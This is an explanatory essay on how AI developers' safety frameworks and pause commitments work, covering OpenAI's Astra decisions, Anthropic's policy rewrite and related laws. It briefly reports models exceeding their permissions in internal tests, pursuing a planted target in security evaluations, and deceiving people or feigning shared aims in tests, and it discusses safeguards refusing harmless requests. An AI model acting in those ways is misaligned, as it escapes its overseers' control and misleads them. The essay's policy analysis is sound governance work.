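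On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Under the framework, development of a Critical model may continue once OpenAI has specified the missing standards. OpenAI described its new protections at length, but it doesn't appear to have published a standard outsiders could use to check whether the protections were enough.

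On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release in the same announcement, so the complete halt never took effect as a separate step. OpenAI had used the 25 days of uncertainty to strengthen its safeguards, as an early trigger is meant to allow.

The evidence left some room for a different decision. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser without expert help. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate evaluation by Irregular, the contractor whose test environments featured in Anthropic's incidents, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting real flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully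 hardened target, meaning one with all its defences in place. OpenAI's threshold refers to "hardened" systems, so a company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have cited Irregular's result.

OpenAI released Astra broadly on 3 September, 27 days after announcing its doubts, but it staged access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Only a small group of testers could use them at first, and more defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's framework lists trusted access as one possible safeguard but doesn't require staged access, so OpenAI went further than its rule on this point.

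### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved it after internal tests in which the model sometimes did things it was not authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters, 2026).

That finding is about the model's behaviour, but the thresholds in OpenAI's framework are based on capabilities. The framework covers behaviour indirectly, because OpenAI can justify a release partly by showing that a model consistently follows instructions, which is hard to claim for a model that exceeds its permissions. But the framework sets no rate of unauthorised actions that would block a release, so outsiders can't tell whether it required OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra or the company chose to.

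A developer could base such a condition on tests like those OpenAI already runs. In one, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and planted a tempting target in the surrounding security systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the target in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A developer could commit to withholding any model that goes after the target in more than a stated percentage of tests.

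Showing that a model's failure rate is below a limit close to zero takes a lot of testing. If a model passes all of *n* independent tests, the developer can be about 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 3/*n*. Passing a hundred tests is consistent with a failure rate of almost 3%, and showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 tests with no failures. The tests also have to resemble real use. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised its system card to emphasise that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings.

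On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to the card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. An agent that works all day has more opportunities to exceed its permissions than a chatbot that answers questions, so a condition on behaviour should apply to each major new use of a model as well as to its first release. OpenAI's framework already treats significant new features as a possible reason for a new assessment.

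### For and against restricting a model as a precaution

Proving that a model is dangerous takes time, and a released model can do harm in the meantime. If OpenAI had waited for a firm finding about Astra, it would have introduced the stricter controls no earlier than 1 September, instead of on 7 August. The delay would have mattered most inside the company, where staff were already working with the model.

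Preparing protections in advance can also let a developer release a model sooner. Anthropic had its ASL-3 protections ready, so it could release Opus 4 without first determining whether the model needed them. A developer without protections ready has to determine this before it can release the model responsibly.

Much of the burden of a restriction falls on people with good reasons to use the restricted ability. A defender who suspects a flaw often builds a small working attack to confirm that the flaw is real and decide how urgently to fix it. OpenAI found that Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with its standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. A defender still waiting for access therefore gets almost no help with this work. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards would at first create more friction than it ultimately intended.

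Biologists are less affected. In SecureBio's tests, Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests they should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the share of harmless requests that got through fell from 99% to 95.3%, so Astra's safeguards were nearly five times as likely to refuse a harmless request. This seems a reasonable trade if the refused requests could have led to a pandemic, but less so if a determined attacker could get the same answers from another model.

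Precautions can also become routine. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025, and 14 months later it still called Astra's High rating precautionary. Astra exceeded OpenAI's warning level on three of the four relevant tests, but OpenAI thinks two of the tests may have become too easy to be useful, and says laboratory studies could change its conclusion. If every new model gets the same label, outsiders can learn little from it about whether the latest model is more dangerous than the last. Biology has a similar problem. Some of the projects that NIH paused in mid-2025 were still on hold more than a year later, pending a review system that could clear them.

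When a developer restricts a model as a precaution, it could also set a deadline for gathering better evidence. For example, it might restrict a model's help with virology and commit to finishing a laboratory study within six months of how much the model helps novices. If the study found that the model gave them little help, the developer would relax the restriction. If the study was late, the restriction would stay and the developer would have to explain the delay publicly.

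### Who gets restricted access

Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix weaknesses in critical systems before others exploited them. SecureBio considers this a success but warns that it worked only because one company chose to act responsibly.

Anthropic soon lost the final say over who could use the model. mattsbiodefense relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company wanted to give about 70 more companies access, for a total of about 120. The White House objected, citing security and a possible shortage of computing power, while federal agencies were using the model. The objection had no clear legal basis, and the publication Transformer called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

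Both sides had a reasonable concern, and a simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose Mythos can find 1,000 serious flaws, and that 50 partners would fix 10% of the remaining flaws each week, while 120 would fix 20%. Suppose also that each partner has a 0.2% chance of losing control of its access in any eight-week period.

| Access before attackers get a similar model | Flaws left | Chance that at least one partner loses control of its access |
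|---|---|---|
| 50 partners for 8 weeks | 430 | 10% |
| 50 partners for 16 weeks | 185 | 18% |
| 120 partners for 8 weeks | 168 | 21% |

With these invented numbers, adding partners reduces the number of flaws about as much as doubling the waiting time, and at about the same risk. It also takes half as long, which matters if a rival might release a similar model in the meantime. This comparison would change if the extra companies had weak security or few important systems to protect. Anthropic and the White House would have had a better basis for their decision if they had estimated these quantities for the 70 companies.

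Under OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, organisations can apply for access for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity and request access. Anyone using Daybreak Blue must turn on extra account security, and OpenAI is taking steps to restrict organisations and places it considers high-risk. Applications give a volunteer who maintains widely used free software a chance of getting access that a hand-picked list might not. But checking many applicants takes longer than choosing a few large companies, and some attackers will pass the checks or take over the account of someone who has.

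A head start for defenders is less useful in biology. Software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks of learning about it, but protecting people against a new virus takes longer. Restricting who can use the model may work better. OpenAI expects that someone making a biological weapon would need repeated help with many steps, which would give the company several chances to notice and close the account. Its biology programme gives broader access to vetted organisations rather than individuals. SecureBio wants a national standard that would keep advanced biological abilities from unverified users by default, so that the decision doesn't depend on each company's own rules.

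## Whether a developer will keep its commitment

A developer can easily promise to stop when the condition for stopping is far from being met, but keeping the promise is harder once it is met. By then, the developer has already received most of the benefits of making the promise, such as easier hiring and friendlier regulators.

### How the incentives change

Suppose a developer has promised to delay any model that reaches its trigger until better safeguards are ready. A model reaches the trigger, and the delay would cost $2 billion in lost business. Going ahead without the safeguards would cause an expected $10 billion of harm, but most of that would fall on other people. The developer's own share, through lawsuits and lost customers, is $0.5 billion. Breaking its word would cost it another $0.5 billion in lost trust. Stopping pays only if

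own share of harm + cost of breaking its word + outside penalty ≥ cost of delay.

With these invented numbers, the penalty must be at least $1 billion, because 0.5 + 0.5 + penalty has to reach 2 (in billions of dollars). Without it, the developer gains $1 billion by going ahead, although a delay that prevented the harm would leave the world $8 billion better off. The penalty must be larger if the developer doubts it will have to pay. If it thinks a regulator would punish it only one time in four, the fine must be at least $4 billion.

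The same promise has a low expected cost when the developer makes it. Suppose the developer sees a 10% chance that the trigger will ever go off, and privately expects to break its word if it does. The promise then has an expected cost of $50 million (10% of $0.5 billion), so it is worth making if it brings in more than that in goodwill. Outsiders therefore can't infer much from a promise alone.

A developer may be able to avoid its commitment without openly breaking it. It can decide that the model hasn't quite reached the trigger, which is easier when the threshold is a description such as "significantly help", or it can rewrite the policy before going ahead. If rewriting costs only $0.1 billion in lost trust, the penalty for going ahead has to rise to $1.4 billion.

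### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy before its most demanding triggers were met. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recounts that Anthropic originally pledged in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next danger level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels".

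Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that pledge. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

For automated AI research, Anthropic's own plan commits it to much less than it recommends for developers in general. Once models reach that threshold, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even users backed by the most powerful states couldn't exploit or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish what it finds. It could do all of this and still be unable to make the strong argument it recommends.

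Anthropic said it made the change because of a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

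Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps part of the pledge in commitments that depend on what competitors do. The table lists them. A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
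| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The commitment to delay when in the lead will rarely apply. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the threshold for automated research, so it may already satisfy the condition about its own models. But it would also need clear evidence about its rivals' unreleased models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei has said the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. The commitment to match careful competitors is just as fragile, because one careless competitor cancels it.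 Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether these situations apply.

Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, and it added a statement saying so in April. If it decides to go ahead with a risky model largely because other companies' models pose similar risks, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. The trust is a separate body that Anthropic set up to protect its public mission. Anthropic must also describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it did to encourage regulation.

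The February rewrite followed smaller retreats. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each danger level before building models at the level below. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic said the relevant threats didn't require protection against such insiders. That may be right, but the timing fits the incentive to relax a standard just before it applies. Some later changes were stricter. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the choice of reviewer.

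Anthropic's main rivals had also made allowances for competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge that it is lowering its safeguards, and judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the measures it described might depend on whether developers across the field adopted similar ones. OpenAI's clause is the most useful of these to outsiders because it sets a minimum level of protection, although that level would be low if the rival were very careless.

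### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who promoted if-then commitments in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on the new policy. In his personal essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he takes significant responsibility for the change and argues that it improves the policy.

He denies that a voluntary pause was ever a main purpose of these policies. He wanted them to push companies to build safeguards sooner, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. METR's 2023 introduction included an escape clause for a developer whose rivals were rushing ahead. The developer could continue if it had exhausted other ways of reducing the danger, but it had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

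Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked when its goals were difficult but achievable. Making models resistant to jailbreaks about chemical and biological weapons required help from many teams with other priorities, and he doubts that Anthropic would have managed it without the policy. But people generally understood the next level of security to mean protecting the weights against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would need this protection within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or accepting similar limits on the business. Staff either made long-shot attempts or improved security gradually and hoped that the deadline wouldn't arrive.

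He also says there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models hadn't crossed the higher thresholds, because under the pledge, declaring that one had would have forced a pause. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. His account is credible partly because it doesn't flatter his employer, and it matches what we would expect given the incentives. But Anthropic could have relieved the pressure without removing the forced pause, by letting an outside evaluator decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

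His most important argument concerns the "grey zone", his term for the period when a developer cannot show that a model is safe and nobody can yet show that it is dangerous. This period may be long. More than nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution, and despite a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A developer that paused at the start of the grey zone might have to wait a long time before others saw a reason to pause too.

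For the same reason, he didn't want to keep the old pledge and invoke an escape clause later. He expected that invoking it would alarm nobody and would lead other companies to conclude that they could scrap a commitment once it became inconvenient. He preferred to revise the policy openly and early. But because Anthropic revised the policy early, it never had to make the admission that METR's clause required.

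### The critics' case

A critic who replied to Karnofsky on the forum accepted that Karnofsky had been fairly consistent, but objected to what other Anthropic employees had said. The critic wrote that employees had, on more than a dozen occasions, described the policy as binding and told him to hold the company to its thresholds. He considered the change a broken promise, even though the policy had always allowed revisions.

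Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whose earlier statements the critic had quoted, answered that he had been defending the narrower claim that the policy clearly specified when Anthropic would pause. Whether the company might later change the policy was, he said, a separate question. The critic replied that if a website promised never to share users' private messages, then amended its privacy policy and shared them all, the users would reasonably feel deceived, even if a clause had permitted the amendment.

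The critic has the stronger argument. People outside the company wanted to know what it would do, and they can learn little about that from a condition the company can remove before it is met. Hubinger did accept that one of his reasons for supporting these policies had failed. He had expected governments to turn them into regulation, which he now considered extremely unlikely.

The critic also argued that the unrealistic security goal had done harm before Anthropic dropped it. Some people wanted the United States to develop advanced AI before China did, and they assumed that American companies could protect their models' weights because Anthropic had committed to doing so. They might have chosen a different strategy if they had expected China to steal the weights. The critic was drawing on personal conversations, so it is hard to know how many people the commitment misled.

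He concluded more broadly that if-then commitments had failed and that advocates should press for laws that take effect immediately. That goes too far if the aim is better safeguards, because the commitment on jailbreaks apparently produced some. But whether the pledge could make a company stop was never tested, because Anthropic removed it first.

### Whether to stop alone

Karnofsky and his critics disagree about what would happen if one company did stop. In the earlier example, going ahead causes $10 billion of expected harm. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model. A developer that stops alone then prevents only $1 billion of expected harm, at a cost of $2 billion. If its pause has a probability *s* of persuading the rival to stop too, it prevents

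1 + 9*s* billion dollars of harm.

This exceeds the cost when *s* is above 1/9, or about 11%. If the pause also adds $1 billion to the expected harm by encouraging the rival to race ahead, *s* has to be above 22%.

Karnofsky thinks a company that pauses alone is unlikely to persuade anyone and risks encouraging its rivals. In early 2026, he expected that such a company would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and would help its competitors raise money and recruit staff. He believed some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. He also argued that a proposal for a general slowdown is most credible when it comes from the company in the lead, so a company that has fallen behind by pausing may find it harder to argue for one.

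The opposing argument is that a pause is credible because it is expensive. Anyone can publish a warning, but a company that forgoes revenue gives outsiders a reason to think it believes what it says. Karnofsky accepts that this could be true in some circumstances. He has a private document describing when he would favour pausing alone, but he doubts that anyone could turn those circumstances into a reliable rule. The critic urged him to publish the document, since even a rough version would let outsiders compare it with what Anthropic does later.

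In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first (Amodei, 2026). He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. This promise leaves a similar gap, because only Anthropic knows what it believes, so outsiders can't tell when the promise requires it to stop.

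Amodei also describes how one company can influence the rest, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and it concerns practices that a rival can copy without giving up much, whereas a rival that copied a long pause would lose far more.

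The events of 2026 provide a little evidence on whether developers will keep their commitments. OpenAI paused training more than once, and Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, so companies will sometimes stop without waiting for their rivals. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced the delay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors therefore didn't treat the delay as a disaster, though other news may also have moved the price. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company's value had fallen from $2 trillion on its first day of trading to about $1.3 trillion, and quotes Amodei on "costly delays".

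These short pauses are some evidence that a company can survive stopping alone for a few weeks, but they are little evidence about the pauses of a year or more that Karnofsky thought the old policy might require. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the gaps between rivals are so small. Mathur says the gap between US and Chinese models is generally six to 12 months, so a pause of a year could use up an American company's whole lead.

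The waiting periods between generations of models also show the difference between stopping alone and stopping together. Anthropic waits 14 days on its own, but Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. He is apparently willing to accept a delay four to six times as long if his competitors have to accept it too.

### Conditions people would have written years ago

Under another proposal, the "retroactive if-then commitment", a developer asks what it would probably have promised before current models existed, in 2020 for example, and acts as if it had made that promise. A developer might plausibly have promised then to pause if an AI system deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done this, at least in tests, so developers would now pause until AI safety researchers agreed on the right safeguards and the developers had put them in place. A model that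 arguably fell just short of a condition would count as having met it, because the purpose is to act on possible danger.

The proposal addresses a real weakness, which is that people get used to warning signs when each looks only slightly worse than the last. Someone who read in 2020 that hundreds of AI agents would break into another company's servers might have expected all such work to stop for more than a few weeks.

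One objection is that nobody made these promises. Someone writing them today already knows what the models have done and can choose conditions that the models have met, so the method loses the main advantage of deciding in advance. A developer could equally claim that it would have set much higher limits.

Conditions written in advance can also turn out to be poor guides. In 2023, Anthropic planned to apply stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, to any model that reached an early level of autonomous replication. A year later it concluded that such a model wouldn't need them, and made the threshold a checkpoint for further testing. Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, but the original condition was partly a placeholder while the company worked out what the threats were.

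The proposed condition for restarting is also too vague. Nobody has defined which researchers must agree, and researchers disagree about many things, so the pause might never end. A developer that adopted the proposal alone would face the same problem with competitors as any company that pauses alone.

A narrower version would use only conditions that developers had published. A developer that removed one would have to report whether its current models would meet the old condition and why the change was safe. Anthropic already gives reasons for most revisions in the policy's list of changes, but it doesn't systematically report what the old rules would now require. Adding this would take little work and would make it much harder to relax a rule just before it applied.

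### Publication, boards and outside evaluators

Publishing a commitment works by making it embarrassing to break. Karnofsky recalls colleagues pointing out that if they changed how the filters against weapons-related questions worked, they would have to explain why in the next update to a public report, which made them more reluctant to weaken the filters. Anthropic also publishes safety goals and grades itself on them, but it chooses the goals itself, and missing one has no fixed consequence.

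Publication works better if people inside the company can contradict what it publishes. Anthropic's policy requires that at least 200 employees receive each risk report without redactions, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Anthropic also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. Nolan reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over AI safety, spoke at a protest of more than 100 people outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Protesters can make breaking a promise more damaging to a developer's reputation, but they can't see unpublished test results.

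A board can stop a chief executive from changing a promise on impulse. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Karnofsky began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, a year before it took effect, so the process does slow changes down. But the board governs the company that the promise is supposed to restrain. In the earlier example, directors who counted only the company's losses would go ahead, even though counting the full $10 billion of harm would lead them to stop. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which allows its directors to consider the public as well as shareholders but doesn't guarantee that they will give the public enough weight.

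Outside evaluators can prevent a developer from quietly deciding that a model hasn't reached its trigger. Under Anthropic's policy, an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company has about 30 days to comment on an almost unredacted risk report and may publish any disagreement. The policy requires this review only when a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out important information, or when the trust requests it. Amodei writes that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's.

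Reviewers who are independent enough may be hard to find. Karnofsky notes that many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the non-profits that do this work. A reviewer that hopes for such donations may hesitate to embarrass the company. Even one that doesn't hesitate can only publish criticism, so the developer still decides whether to stop.

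### What the law requires

Some governments now require developers to publish the kind of frameworks that companies first wrote voluntarily. GovAI describes those voluntary frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

| Law | Must the developer set capability thresholds? | Must it follow its framework? | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
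| California's SB 53 | Yes, but it chooses them | Yes, but it can change the framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, but it chooses them | Yes, but it can change the framework | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Only if it has signed the code | If it has signed, it may go ahead only when it judges the risk acceptable | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

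SB 53 applies its main duties to developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the law, failing to follow a published framework is an offence in itself, but a developer can revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge, and it did not require the company to keep it. Anthropic's SB 53 compliance document is also separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a breach of the policy would not necessarily break the law.

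The EU's rules have more force. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever they have promised. The code of practice is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must show in another way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026, and it can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. However, the developer first judges whether a risk is acceptable, so the Commission would have to be willing to challenge that judgment.

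A California fine of $1 million is a thousandth of the $1 billion penalty the example requires. The fine might still matter if an official finding damaged the company's reputation much more than a critic's complaint would. An EU fine of 3% of turnover reaches $1 billion when a company's turnover is about $33 billion. If the company expects to pay only one time in four, its turnover must be about $133 billion for the threat to be large enough.

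The White House accord of September 2026 adds less assurance because it is voluntary and a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty. Scripps News describes it as a commitment by several top AI companies to police themselves, and Amodei notes that it encourages the use of embedded evaluators.

Governments enforce rules on biology research mainly through public funding. A laboratory that breaks the July 2026 rules can lose its federal funding for years. Private AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so a government can't stop their work by withdrawing grants. It could refuse to buy their models, but a company with enough other customers could accept that loss.

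Amodei has proposed a stronger measure, a law under which government agencies or licensed organisations would test frontier models. Regulators could block a release, or even training and internal use, if they found the risk unacceptable. Mathur reports that developers would also have to assess their risks before training or internal deployment. A power to block doesn't rely on a fine large enough to deter the developer, because going ahead would be unlawful even if the developer paid. But it works only if regulators understand the evidence and are willing to delay a valuable product.

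A law that applied to every developer would also make stopping cheaper. In the example, the delay cost $2 billion partly because customers would move to a rival. If rivals with equally dangerous models also had to wait, the delay might cost only $0.8 billion. That is less than the $1 billion total of the developer's share of the harm and the cost of breaking its word, so the developer would be better off stopping even without a fine. An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, though, so it would reduce the cost of stopping by less if the delay lasted long enough for them to catch up.
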